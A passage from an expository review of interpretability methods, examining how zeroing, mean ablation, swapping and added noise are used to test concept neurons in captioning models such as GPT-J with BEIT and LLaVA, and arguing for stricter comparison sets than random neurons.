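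In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compared swapping with zeroing on the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in GPT-2 small, and found that the choice of method could change how the parts ranked. Given "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the model's top prediction was "Yahoo". When they replaced the first feed-forward part's output with its output for "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell to 95th place. Over 500 pairs of prompts, swapping this part's output disturbed the answer 2.3 times as much as zeroing it, measured by the average squared change in the gap between the correct answer's logit and a wrong answer's. Among the 24 parts, it ranked ninth by zero ablation and first by their swap-based method. For feed-forward parts in late layers, swapping disturbed the answer about as much as zeroing did, or less.

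Guo and colleagues' explanation is that this first part carries content, here mostly about which relation the sentence expresses, and that wrong content can do more damage than missing content. A neuron for "horse" might behave the same way. Zeroing it would weaken the evidence for a horse, while a swapped value could add evidence for something else.

Neither zeroing nor resampling is always more damaging. In Li and Janson's experiment, the average losses from the two were nearly equal. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, usually found resampling the most damaging. They removed half of the units inside attention, chosen at random. A vision transformer's image classification accuracy fell from 80.3 percent to 48.7 percent with either zeroing or mean ablation, and to 39.3 percent when the replacement activations came from images of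 random pixels. In the language model Mistral 7B, accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1 percent to 48.0 percent with zeroing, to 49.7 percent with mean ablation, and to between 17.9 and 27.0 percent when the replacements came from three kinds of random text.

Two features of this experiment limit what it implies for concept neurons. Random pixels and random characters are stranger inputs than a second photograph, so swapping in activations from an ordinary photograph would probably do less harm. Most of the attention units also had activations centred on zero, so their mean was close to zero. Pochinkov and colleagues chose attention units partly because they lack the activation function that makes feed-forward neurons favour positive values. Captioning tests concern feed-forward neurons, whose mean activations could be further from zero.

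Researchers also draw opposite practical conclusions. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* warns that both zeroing and averaging can push activations outside their normal range. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), a study of models that score other models' answers, reports more variable results with averaging, so it uses zeroing. But a method can give stable results and still measure the wrong thing, as zeroing C would if it lowered the logit of "horse" by 5 every time.

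Zeroing can also give unstable results in some cases. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) compares the picture-naming errors of damaged multimodal models with those of people with aphasia, a language disorder. The results of zeroing depended heavily on which units within a layer the researchers chose, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 23.6 percent, compared with 5.3 percent for random noise. A single random set is therefore a risky basis for comparison when neurons are zeroed.

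### The first ablation test in a captioning model

Schwettmann and colleagues introduced the comparison of top-ranked and random neurons to image captioning. For each photograph in the COCO validation set, they had GPT-J, connected to the image encoder BEIT, generate a caption, and calculated every neuron's attribution score for the first noun. They chose the first noun because it comes soon after the image in the input and so depends less on words the model has already generated. They then removed up to 6,400 neurons, starting with the highest-scoring, and recorded the noun's probability. For comparison, they removed the same number of random neurons from the same layers.

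Removing 6,400 top-scoring neurons, about 1.4 percent of GPT-J's 458,752, produced the average fall of 80 percent mentioned earlier, while removing random neurons had little effect. A random draw of 6,400 neurons from the whole model would include only about 89 of the top 6,400.

Schwettmann and colleagues don't state what value they replaced the activations with. They most likely used zero, because their score estimates the effect of setting a neuron to zero. They also don't specify whether they removed a neuron at every position or only at the image patches where it had scored highly. Both choices would affect a replication. If they did use zero, some of the 80 percent could come from neurons like C.

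The small scores make the large number of neurons less surprising. Suppose a noun's probability falls from 50 percent to 10 percent, a relative drop of 80 percent. If the other logits stay the same, the noun's logit has to fall by ln 9, or about 2.2. In the example image with the highest scores, the top twenty scores add up to only 0.15, but across 6,400 neurons, a loss of 2.2 requires an average of only about 0.0003 per neuron.

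### How the captions changed

In a second experiment, Schwettmann and colleagues let the damaged model write a new caption after they had removed 50, 100, 200 and so on up to 6,400 neurons. They compared it with the original caption using BERTScore. They also repeated the removal with only the "interpretable" neurons, the half of the high scorers whose top tokens are mostly English words. One of their randomly sampled photographs shows a surfer:

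| Neurons removed | Top-ranked | Top-ranked and interpretable | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a man surfing on a wave | a man surfing on a wave | a man surfing on a wave |
| 50 | a man in a kayak on a lake | a man surfing on a wave | a man surfing on a wave |
| 800 | a man in a kayak | a surfer riding a wave | a man surfing on a wave |
| 1,600 | a girl in a red dress walking on the beach | a surfer riding a wave | a man surfing on a wave |
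| 6,400 | a girl in the water | a girl in a dress | a man surfing on a wave |

The paper lists eight such photographs. Removing 6,400 top-ranked neurons made all eight captions lose their first noun. Removing only interpretable neurons did the same to seven, while the eighth, "the team during the match", became "the team". When random neurons were removed, all eight captions kept their first noun, and the only change in wording was that "the facade of the cathedral" became "the facade". The average BERTScores over the eight images were 0.56 for top-ranked neurons, 0.58 for interpretable ones and 0.97 for random ones. For scale, "the soldiers" still scores 0.46 against the original "a man and his horse".

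Schwettmann and colleagues also report a strong decline over the whole validation set, with or without the filter. The filter discards about half of the high scorers, so a list of 6,400 interpretable neurons includes lower-scoring neurons, down to roughly the 12,800th place if the proportion holds. The captions still change as much, which suggests that the neurons with unreadable output rows aren't needed for the effect, though they may still be active. In the eight examples, removing the top 50 neurons changed five captions without the filter and three with it.

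The results of removing the first 50 neurons also give little support to the idea that the highest scorers for a noun are neurons for that noun alone, though eight examples can't settle this. Five of the eight captions had changed by that point, but none had lost its first noun. In the surfing example, the researchers had ranked neurons for "man", but the man stayed until they had removed 1,600 neurons, while the surfing and the wave disappeared immediately. In the cathedral example, they had ranked neurons for "facade", and the first change was from "cathedral" to "church". Perhaps the top neurons carry information about the whole scene, and the choice of "man" partly depends on that information.

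The effect doesn't always grow steadily as more neurons are removed, either. Removing 100 neurons changed "a dog with a cat" to "a lion and a zebra", but removing 200 gave "a dog and a cat" again, and removing 400 gave "a lion and a lioness". A researcher who tests only one of these numbers could reach the wrong conclusion about whether the neurons matter for "dog".

### How much of the result the score guarantees

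The ranking and the test are not independent, because the score that Schwettmann and colleagues used estimates the effect of removing a neuron, and their experiment then measures that effect for the same noun in the same caption of the same image. A large loss after removing the neurons with the largest predicted losses is therefore partly a check that the prediction works. The result for random neurons is also predictable, because most neurons have scores near zero and positive and negative scores partly cancel.

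The shared baseline strengthens the dependence. The attribution score is 5 for C and 2 for D, and zero ablation ranks them in the same order. A neuron that only makes a constant contribution can therefore score high enough to enter the list, and the test can then appear to confirm it. Mean ablation, or swapping in the neuron's activation from a picture without the object, would reveal that the contribution is constant.

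Still, the prediction could have failed, because the score describes a small change to one neuron with the others unchanged, while the experiment completely removed thousands together. In the earlier example of neurons A and B, the scores added up to more than twice the real loss because both included the same output. Later layers can also make up for missing neurons. The fall of 80 percent shows that the ranking remains useful for large joint removals despite these errors. It doesn't show that the individual scores are accurate, since an average effect far below those of the top neurons would be enough to produce that fall.

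The score estimates a neuron's effect on the noun's logit, but the researchers measured the noun's probability, which also depends on the other logits. A neuron that raised every logit equally could have a high score, yet removing it would leave all probabilities unchanged. The finding therefore also implies that the top-ranked neurons, taken together, favoured the noun over its competitors, which their scores did not guarantee.

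The objection is more serious for some claims than for others. Choosing and testing neurons on the same image is legitimate if the claim is that they helped cause that image's caption, because the measured drop is a real effect in that run. But to show that they are the model's neurons for "horse", the test has to use other photographs of horses. A neuron may score highly on one photograph because of the fence behind the horse or the angle of the light, and testing it on that photograph would not distinguish it from a neuron that responds to horses in general.

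A held-out test would rank neurons on one set of horse photographs, then remove the top-ranked neurons while the model describes new horse photographs. Schwettmann and colleagues had most of what this test requires from their selectivity check on ten ImageNet classes, but they did not report removing the neurons they selected in that check.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran a test of this kind on text-only models. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they listed the 10 percent of neurons with the highest scores, then kept the neurons that appeared on at least half of the lists. They zeroed these neurons on 200 new examples and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from zeroing an equally large random set of the remaining neurons. Zeroing the selected neurons clearly reduced accuracy more in four of six tasks, and the conclusions held when they repeated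 the experiments with mean ablation. Their score also avoids the problem with C because it multiplies the gradient by the difference in activation between the original input and an altered one, so a neuron with the same activation on both inputs gets a score of zero.

But the neurons they kept made up only a small part of each list, with a median share of 3.9 percent under one of their two scoring methods and 4.5 percent under the other. If captioning models are similar, most of the neurons that rank highly for "horse" on one photograph will not do so on the next, so a list from a single image would be a poor choice for a held-out test. Li and Subramani's results suggest that a list combined from many photographs could still pass such a test.

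## Adding noise to neurons

A researcher can add random numbers to a neuron instead of replacing its activation, as Pan and colleagues did with their top-ranked neurons. The numbers can be added to the activation or to the output row, and this choice largely determines what a comparison with random neurons can show.

### Noise on the activation and noise on the output row

Neuron i normally adds o_i w_i to the residual stream. Adding a random number ε to its activation turns this into (o_i + ε) w_i, so the stream changes by

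ε w_i

The change points along the neuron's output row, forwards or backwards depending on the sign of ε. Its size is the same whether the neuron was strongly active or silent.

Adding a random vector n to the output row turns the neuron's output into o_i (w_i + n), so the stream changes by

o_i n

This change has a random direction, and its size grows with the activation. If the neuron is inactive, the noise has no effect. The original output, o_i w_i, also stays in the stream in full, so a neuron that promotes "horse" still promotes it.

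The sizes can differ enormously. Suppose that the residual stream has 5,120 entries, as in LLaVA, that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases, and that the output row has a length of 1.4. (A row has this length if its weights are typically around 0.02, a common order of magnitude in models of this size.) The perturbation size is then roughly as follows, with the change from zero ablation for comparison:

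| Intervention | Change in the residual stream | Size if the activation is 2 | Size if the activation is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | −o_i w_i | 2.8 | 0.028 |
| Noise on the activation | ε w_i | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Noise on the output row | o_i n | 72 | 0.7 |

Adding the same amount of noise to both neurons can disturb one much more than the other. A shift of 0.5 is small for a neuron whose activation often reaches 5, but it may push a neuron that rarely exceeds 0.1 far outside its normal range. If this biases the comparison, it probably makes the random neurons look more important than they are.

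Noise with a mean of zero also strengthens a neuron as often as it weakens it. The earlier neuron adds 1.5 to the logit of "horse" per unit of activation, so an ε of +1 raises the probability of "horse" from 84 to 96 percent, while an ε of −1 lowers it to 55 percent. A single draw can therefore make the word that the researcher is trying to remove more likely.

Finally, a researcher can limit activation noise to chosen token positions, as Sato and Takagi did. Noise on the output row affects every position where the neuron is active, whether in the image patches, the request or the caption, because the row is the same at every position.

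### Five neurons at a time in LLaVA

In the 2024 version of their study, Pan and colleagues added noise to the output rows of the five top-ranked neurons for a noun in LLaVA's caption, and then had the model describe the same image again. They drew the noise from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. For comparison, they did the same to five randomly chosen neurons. Their main example is a photograph of a tree:

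| Disturbed neurons | LLaVA's caption |
|---|---|
| None | a tree with many branches and leaves, set against a blue sky |
| Top five for "tree" | a Hamon's Garden, featuring a Hamon' the S the Hamon's … |
| Top five for "branches" | ameshupelageaameshupelageaamesh… |
| Top five for "leaves" | a tree with branches spread out, surrounded by tree branches and Homosassa, Florida … |
| Top five for "sky" | a tree with leaves, possibly a palm tree, with a large and sturdy trunk … |
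| Five random neurons | a tree with many branches and leaves, set against a blue sky |

Adding noise to the neurons for "leaves" or "sky" removed the word and left a mostly readable caption, while adding noise to those for "tree" or "branches" produced gibberish. The readable captions also lost other words. The caption without "leaves" doesn't mention the sky, and the one without "sky" doesn't mention branches.

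Pan and colleagues give no aggregate figure for this test, although they ran their other measurements on up to 1,000 images. An appendix prints the captions for four more photographs, which allows a rough count. Of the 18 nouns tested there, 14 disappeared from the caption. The exceptions were "building", "village", "street" and, in a photograph of a man hanging from a branch, "tree". Adding the four nouns of the main example gives 18 disappearances out of 22. In some of these cases only the wording changed, as when "man" became "person" and "field" became "countryside". Only one caption in the appendix, the one for "apartment", is as garbled as the two in the main example, so gibberish was less common than that example suggests. Adding noise to random neurons left all five captions unchanged.

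Each result is a single caption, so the study doesn't show how much the outcome would vary with another draw of noise or another five random neurons. Pan and colleagues don't say how they chose the five photographs, and they report this test only for LLaVA.

In 18 of the 22 cases, the captions with and without noise differ before the noun whose neurons were disturbed. With greedy decoding, LLaVA's caption should stay the same until the noise changes the choice of a word, so if these neurons mattered only when their own noun was due, the two captions should match up to that point. The photograph of the hanging man, for example, originally got the caption "a man hanging from a tree branch while wearing a hat". Noise on the "hat" neurons changed the second word from "man" to "person". These neurons must therefore have been active enough to affect the caption well before the model reached "hat",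 perhaps while it was processing the image.

### How large the disturbance was

Pan and colleagues don't report how far their noise moved the residual stream. The estimate below is based on their description of the noise and on assumptions about the activations.

Each of the 5,120 entries of the noise vector n has an average square of 0.5² = 0.25. The average squared length of n is therefore 5,120 × 0.25 = 1,280, which gives

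‖n‖ ≈ 0.5 × √5120 ≈ 36

With so many entries, the length hardly varies from draw to draw. It rarely differs from 36 by more than 1. The perturbation size for one neuron at one position is then

‖o_i n‖ ≈ 36 |o_i|

A neuron with an activation of 2 injects a random vector of length 72, compared with 0.7 for an activation of 0.02. Separate noise vectors are nearly at right angles, so their squared lengths add. Five neurons in the same layer therefore inject a combined vector of length about 160 if their activations are 2, and about 1.6 if they are 0.02.

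These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the usual length of the residual vector. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, measured the entries of a residual vector in LLaMA2-13B, which has the same architecture as the language model inside LLaVA. The median magnitude was 0.4, and the largest tenth started at about 1.1. If the entries roughly follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is between 0.6 and 0.7, which gives a vector length of 40 to 50. This estimate excludes the first token, where a few entries are far larger.

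A random vector of length 72 is thus longer than the original residual vector, while one of length 0.7 changes the residual vector by less than 2 percent. The model rescales the residual vector before each sublayer and before the unembedding matrix, so adding a large random vector also shrinks the original part. If the original vector has a length of 45 and the random vector a length of 72, the original part after rescaling is about 53 percent of the size it would have without the noise. The relative effect is probably smaller in the last layers, where many of Pan and colleagues' top-ranked neurons lie, because residual vectors usually grow with depth.

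The contribution scores give some indication of whether activations of 2 and 0.02 are realistic. Neither the paper nor the documentation for Pan and colleagues' released code gives typical activations or row lengths, although the code can return activations. For the LLaVA examples that the paper lists, the top five scores for a noun range from 0.321 to 3.676. The score's second factor, u_t·w_i, can't exceed the product of the lengths of u_t and w_i. If both lengths are about 1.4, the neuron with the highest score must have an activation of at least 1.9, and the one with the lowest at least 0.16. The true activations are probably several times higher, because two vectors are seldom perfectly aligned.

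The random neurons are harder to place, but there are good reasons to expect low activations. LLaVA's language model has more than half a million neurons, and most of them probably do little at any given moment. If one in a hundred is strongly active, a random draw of five will miss all of them 95 percent of the time. The differences between neurons can also be extreme. *House of Cards*, a study of unusually large values in language models, reports that in Llama-2 and several other model families an explosive increase occurs first in the middle of a feed-forward layer, among the neuron activations themselves. (*House of Cards* (2024) found these values at the first position or at a marker for the start of the text, so a captioning test would meet them there.)

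The size of the noise may also explain why adding it to five neurons was enough to change LLaVA's captions, while Schwettmann and colleagues had to remove 1,600 neurons before "man" disappeared from the caption of the surfing photograph. With the row length assumed above, adding noise to one neuron's output row moves the residual stream about 25 times as far as zeroing that neuron. The two studies also used different models and rankings, so the size of the noise can only be part of the explanation.

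### Why row noise can't test what a neuron writes

A more serious problem is that the neuron's own output row does not appear in the formula o_i n. Suppose neurons E and F are in the same layer and have the same activation o at every position, but E's output row promotes "horse" and F's promotes line breaks. Adding noise n to either row leaves that neuron's output in place and adds o n to the residual stream. If the noise comes from the same distribution, the two tests must on average change the caption by the same amount.

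The contribution score differs from a ranking by activation because it combines a neuron's activation with its direct effect on the target token. Pan and colleagues' noise test responds only to activation. It can show that a neuron is active at a point in the computation where a disturbance matters, but not that the neuron's output promotes "horse".

The disturbed noun may have disappeared in most of the examples because of timing. A neuron that responds to leaves is likely to be most active when the model attends to leaves or is about to name them, so its noise arrives when the model is choosing that word. This would be evidence that the neuron's activity is related to leaves, but adding noise to any other neuron in the same layer that was active at the same moments would have the same effect.

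The captions look like the effect of adding large random vectors. The noise added to a neuron's output row stays the same throughout the caption, so it promotes the same arbitrary tokens whenever the neuron is active. This may be why odd words recur. "Hamon's" appears repeatedly in the "tree" caption, and noise on the neurons for "balconies" in another photograph produced "eradicated trees" three times in one sentence.

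In the earlier comparison with aphasia, the effects of noise depended little on which units received it. This consistency helps when the aim is to damage a model by a controlled amount. It could be a drawback for identifying concept neurons, because a method that gives similar results for any choice of units can't distinguish concept neurons from other neurons.

### Comparisons that would separate concept from activation

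Pan and colleagues already had a suitable comparison group in their baseline, which ranks neurons by activation alone, but they report no captions with noise on those neurons. Based on the calculation above, noise on the output rows of the most active neurons should disrupt a caption at least as badly as noise on equally placed concept neurons. If the captions stayed intact, perturbation size could not be the main explanation for the original result.

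The two rankings also overlap. L39.U212, the neuron that topped the activation ranking for the church photograph, ranks third for "toy" in one of Pan and colleagues' examples and in the top four for "dirt", "fence" and "fists" in others. A test of the top five neurons for "toy" would therefore include a very active neuron with no visible connection to toys. "Fence" and "fists" share three of their top four neurons, though they come from different photographs, probably because the researchers rank neurons for a noun's first token and both words may begin with the token "f".

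A more systematic version would pair each top-ranked neuron with one that has a similar activation but a low concept score. Zhou (2026) prepared such controls in *FearCaut-Qwen* for a vision-language model that assesses earthquake damage, using every neuron's mean absolute activation to build comparison sets of matching magnitude. For noise on output rows, the activations would have to match at the image patches and throughout the caption, because the noise acts there too.

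The researcher could also keep the random neurons and scale up their noise. To inject a vector of length 72, a neuron with an activation of 0.02 needs noise with a standard deviation of 50 instead of 0.5. This noise gives the intended length only at the position for which the researcher calculated it. If the same neuron had an activation of 1 at one of the image patches, it would inject a vector of length 3,600 there. Adding a random vector of fixed length directly to the residual stream, at the same layer and positions, avoids this problem and requires no neurons.

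Matching the size of the weight changes is not enough. *DV-Lens* (2026), a study of how language models organise their parameters, compared targeted weight edits with random edits to randomly chosen columns, rescaled to the same size. The targeted edits succeeded in 30.82 percent of cases on average and the random ones in 3.13 percent, with one random draw per setting. The size of the weight change is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. Pan and colleagues' two groups already had weight changes of equal size, since both received five noise vectors of length 36, but the activations that multiplied those vectors differed.

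*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) tests the effect of removing features, which are directions that a separately trained network extracts from a model's activations. It compares target features with random ones and matches the two groups by the size of the removal, which is the quantity that matters here. The researchers add random features one by one until the vector they remove from the residual stream is about as long as the one for the target features, so the groups can contain different numbers of features.

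These comparisons could all show whether size explains the contrast with random neurons. Testing what a neuron writes also requires a disturbance along its output row. One way is to add noise to the activations of E and F, scaled so that ε‖w_i‖ is the same for both. The disturbances then have equal length but different directions, so a difference in the captions can come from the content of the rows. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses a similar design, adding noise of the same scale to selected features of an image model and to an equal number of random ones. At the highest noise level, the model's loss rose by about 1.45 to 3.40 for the selected features and by no more than 0.0058 for the random ones. Equal noise on two features can still change later layers by different amounts, so even this design doesn't guarantee equal perturbation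 size.

### How much size explains in other experiments

Comparing the effects of changing equal numbers of units can mislead. In LLaMA2-13B, two entries of the residual vector at the first token have values of about −1,278 and −788, almost regardless of the text. When Sun and colleagues set both to zero in one layer, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Zeroing the same number of ordinary-sized entries did no harm. But replacing the two large entries with their averages left the perplexity at 4.88, so they carry almost no information about the text. A researcher who saw only the comparison with ordinary entries could easily have concluded that the two large ones represent something important in the text.

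In other experiments, disturbances of equal size had very different effects depending on their direction. Zhou added a "fear" direction to the residual stream of Qwen2.5-VL, and the model went from flagging 27.0 percent of unsafe buildings to flagging 75.7 percent. Random directions of the same length had no significant effect. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether models can report where researchers have injected a concept into the residual stream. The three models located random vectors of equal length in 0 to 6.71 percent of cases.

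*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) found a larger effect of vector size alone. The researchers copied residual vectors from one run of a text-only model into another. In about 65,000 cases selected because this led to the right answer, they replaced the copied vector with a random one of the same length, and 20.7 percent still succeeded. They attribute roughly a fifth of the effect to disturbance in general.

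These results suggest that size often explains only a small part of an effect, but in those experiments both groups received disturbances of equal length. In Pan and colleagues' test, the lengths could easily differ by a factor of 100, so we can't assume that size explains only a small part of the effect there.

Even with equal lengths, the comparison may still be unfair if the neurons are in different layers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that when researchers injected vectors into a language model, later layers steadily reduced them, returning the residual stream towards its undisturbed state. A vector from layer 10 has many layers in which to fade, while one from the last layer goes straight to the unembedding matrix. Pan and colleagues found their top-ranked neurons mostly in the higher layers, but don't say whether they drew the random neurons from the same layers.

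Repeating the test at several noise levels would also help. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the noise vector would be about as long as the output row assumed above, and a neuron with an activation of 2 would add a vector of length 2.9 instead of 72. If the noun disappeared at this level while the rest of the caption survived, general damage to the model would be a less likely explanation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends choosing such controls to fit the claim, because varying an intervention's strength and matching its length address different objections. However, when noise is added to output rows, E and F give the same result, and changing the noise level would not solve that problem.

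## Random neurons as a comparison, and stricter alternatives

If disturbing five top-ranked neurons changes a caption and disturbing five random ones doesn't, this rules out only the explanation that disturbing any five neurons would have had the same effect. Top-ranked neurons can differ from most neurons in many ways. They may be more active, have longer output rows or lie in more sensitive layers. A ranking that favours neurons for any of these reasons can select ones that affect the caption more than random neurons do, even if they have nothing to do with the concept being tested, such as horses.

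### How low the bar can be

The language model in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA has 40 layers of 13,824 neurons, or 552,960 in total. Suppose that 500 of them matter for a caption, in the sense that disturbing any one of them would change it. The chance that five random neurons include at least one of the 500 is

1 − (1 − 500/552,960)^5 ≈ 0.0045

or 0.45 percent. If 5,000 neurons matter, the chance is still only 4.4 percent.

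Now suppose that only 20 of the 500 neurons relate to horses, while the others help with grammar, the field or ending the sentence. A useless ranking that picked five of the 500 at random would miss all 20 horse neurons 81 percent of the time. Its five neurons would still change the caption every time, while the random neurons used for comparison almost never would.

Some of LLaVA's neurons matter whatever the image shows. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, ranked the neurons of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 by the size of their activation alone. They then disabled them one after another while the model described objects from ten categories, such as dogs, cups and trains. Disabling five neurons was enough to destroy the output in every category. Perplexity rose 2,200- to 4,900-fold, and the model produced only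 end-of-sentence tokens.

This model has about 352,000 neurons, so a random set of five would include one of those five about once in 14,000 draws. A researcher who mistook those five for "dog" neurons and compared them with a random set would almost certainly have seen a perfect contrast. The problem is less severe in some other models. In InstructBLIP, Lu and colleagues had to disable between 1,200 neurons (for cars) and 10,600 (for trains) before the output collapsed.

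A stricter comparison set resembles the top-ranked neurons in some respect, so that this respect can no longer explain the difference:

| Comparison | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Random neurons, same number | Disturbing any neurons in this number has the same effect |
| Random neurons from the same layers | Those layers are sensitive, whichever neurons the researcher picks |
| Random neurons from the same module | That type of component is sensitive |
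| Neurons with equal activation | Any neurons this active have the same effect |
| Neurons with equal output-row length | Any neurons with weights this large have the same effect |
| Top neurons for another concept in the same image | The neurons matter for this caption, but not for this word in particular |
| Top neurons by a rival ranking | A simpler score finds neurons that matter as much |
| As many random neurons as it takes to equal the effect | The top-ranked neurons matter only slightly more than average |

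### The same layers and modules

Random neurons from the whole model are spread evenly over its layers, but top-ranked ones usually aren't. If all five top-ranked neurons are in the last ten of LLaVA's 40 layers, the chance that five random ones are all in those layers too is (1/4)^5, or about one in a thousand. Drawing the random neurons from the same layers as the top-ranked ones, as Schwettmann and colleagues did, removes this difference and takes no extra work.

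Random neurons described as "matched" may match the comparison group only in number, as in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026). The study compared neurons associated with particular languages in text-only models with "matched random" sets drawn uniformly from the whole model. Earlier work cited in the paper had found language-specific neurons mainly in early and late layers, so the two groups probably also differed in depth.

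In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) made comparisons by module in text-only models. They looked for "keystone neurons", which stay highly active whatever the task. They use "neuron" more broadly than captioning studies do, for any row or column of a weight matrix, including the matrices in attention. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,245,184 neurons by this count. They ran four prompts (a general-knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a programming task and a word problem in Chinese), kept the neurons that were among the most active on all four, and zeroed the top-ranked ones.

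In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing 90 keystone neurons reduced accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks that the prompts came from. One of these is MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so a score of zero means the model no longer gives usable answers. Zeroing 90 random neurons only lowered the MMLU score from 71.3 to 70.6 percent.

Next, Ji and colleagues drew the same number of random neurons from one type of weight matrix at a time. In Llama, MMLU accuracy stayed between 70.2 and 71.8 percent. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the keystone set has 1,077 neurons, the type of matrix mattered more. Zeroing random neurons in the attention keys lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 74.8 to 62.8 percent, while no other type brought it below 69.2. The effect of zeroing random neurons therefore varies with the type of matrix, but by far too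 little to explain a fall to zero.

These sets aren't matched to the keystone neurons by layer. In another test, the researchers replaced each keystone neuron with a random one from the same layer and module, and accuracy again fell to zero. This answers the objection that zero is an unnatural value for a neuron, but it doesn't show how sensitive those layers are in general, because the researchers still changed the keystone neurons and left their neighbours intact.

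In most captioning studies, every candidate is a feed-forward neuron in the language model, so the top-ranked and random neurons come from the same module. The module would matter if the ranking also covered the image encoder. Lu and colleagues found that disabling neurons in the vision components of their models degraded visual understanding without causing the collapse.

### Equal activation and equal weights

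Ji and colleagues also zeroed the neurons with the largest weights, again in equal number. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmark fell from 49.6 to 29.5 percent in Llama and from 74.8 to 10.8 percent in Qwen. Qwen therefore lost about 86 percent of its original accuracy under a ranking that uses no information about any task, although the researchers correctly stress that the collapse was not complete. Zeroing random neurons lowered Qwen's accuracy only to 68.8 percent. With random neurons as the only comparison, the researchers could not have known how much of the remaining gap comes from large weights.

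For zero ablation, neither activation nor row length is the right quantity to match on its own. Zeroing neuron i changes the residual stream by a vector of length

|o_i| × ‖w_i‖

so removing a neuron with an activation of 2 and an output row of length 1.4 causes a change of the same size as removing one with an activation of 4 and a row of length 0.7. A matched set should have similar products. For mean ablation, the quantity to match is |o_i − ō_i| × ‖w_i‖.

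A researcher can draw such a set by sorting the neurons of each layer into bins by this product, then picking a random neuron from the same bin as each top-ranked neuron. The draw should skip neurons that also score highly for the concept, because including real horse neurons in the matched set would make the difference look smaller than it is.

Some neurons have no equally active match. With 100 bins, each layer of LLaVA-13B would have about 138 neurons per bin, but the strongest neuron in the top bin could still be ten times as active as the others in that bin. Keystone neurons are an example, because their activation is high on average and varies little, while most other neurons cluster near zero. Ji and colleagues include no comparison with equally active neurons, and for the most extreme cases they probably couldn't have found any. Their results therefore can't show whether these neurons'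 effects come from the content of their signals or from the signals' strength. For neurons of this kind, a fallback would be to add a random vector of equal length to the residual stream.

### Neurons for another concept

The top-ranked neurons for "field" are a strict comparison for the "horse" neurons, because the same ranking selected them for the same caption. They are likely to be about as active as the "horse" neurons, to lie at a similar depth and to matter for the caption. If the "horse" neurons are specific to that word, disturbing them should remove "horse" from the caption more often than disturbing the "field" neurons does.

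Pan and colleagues' photograph of a tree allows a small comparison of this kind, although they didn't present it as one. The target noun disappeared from both of the disturbed captions that stayed readable, while four of the six other nouns remained. This suggests some specificity, but the evidence comes from only one photograph.

Lists for different concepts may also overlap. *From Heads to Neurons* selected the top 1 percent of neurons for each of four tasks: answering questions about an image, reading text in it, captioning it and matching it to a caption. Intervening on neurons that appeared on several lists damaged performance more than intervening on neurons on only one. For captioning, the most damaging pair of tasks included text reading, apparently because many of the images contained text. With the text removed from the images, the most damaging pair was captioning and question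 answering.

If the lists for "horse" and "field" overlap in the same way, much of the damage may come from the neurons they share. Disturbing the horse-only, field-only and shared neurons separately would help to check this.

### Neurons from a rival ranking

To test whether a score for ranking neurons improves on a simpler one, researchers can disable the top neurons from each ranking and compare the effects. *From Heads to Neurons* did this for captioning, using the top 1 percent of neurons in each ranking (about 3,500 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). The table shows the percentage drop in BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with captions written by people.

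| Ranking | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| How often a neuron is active | 8.7 | 14.5 |
| Average activation | 11.9 | 9.9 |
| Entropy of activation frequency | 12.2 | 6.2 |
| The study's score without attention heads | 6.2 | 10.5 |
| The study's full score | 19.8 | 24.8 |

Every ranking beats random neurons in both LLaVA and Qwen, including the three that use only activation statistics. The order of those three from best to worst is reversed between the two models. Any one of them could have seemed successful if it had been compared only with random neurons.

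The full score's advantage is much smaller over rival rankings than over random neurons. In LLaVA, its top-ranked neurons did 8.6 times as much damage as random ones but only 1.6 times as much as those chosen by the best activation ranking. In Qwen, the figures are 7.5 and 1.7. When the researchers guided the score with randomly chosen attention heads, the neurons it selected still produced a fall of 18.0 percent in Qwen, so the choice of heads accounts for only part of the gain in that model.

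The published text-reading results call for some caution because the figures for the three activation rankings are identical in LLaVA and Qwen to two decimal places. Two different models are unlikely to produce the same figures, so a copying error seems likely. The captioning figures do not repeat in this way.

The study tested more methods of choosing neurons on question answering. In LLaVA, ablating the neurons chosen by direct logit attribution, which resembles the contribution score, lowered accuracy by 7.4 percent. The drop was 20.8 percent with a gradient-based method, 27.3 percent with the full score and 0.85 percent with random neurons. The larger drop with the gradient-based method than with direct logit attribution fits the earlier example of neurons A and B, where the gradient predicted the effect of ablation better.

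The researchers also tried to improve the model by training a scaling factor for each neuron in a selected group. In LLaVA, this raised the BLEU-4 score from 0.1285 to 0.1407, while the same training on random neurons gave 0.1260. An improvement is stronger evidence than damage that the selected neurons affect the description, because most careless changes to a network make it worse.

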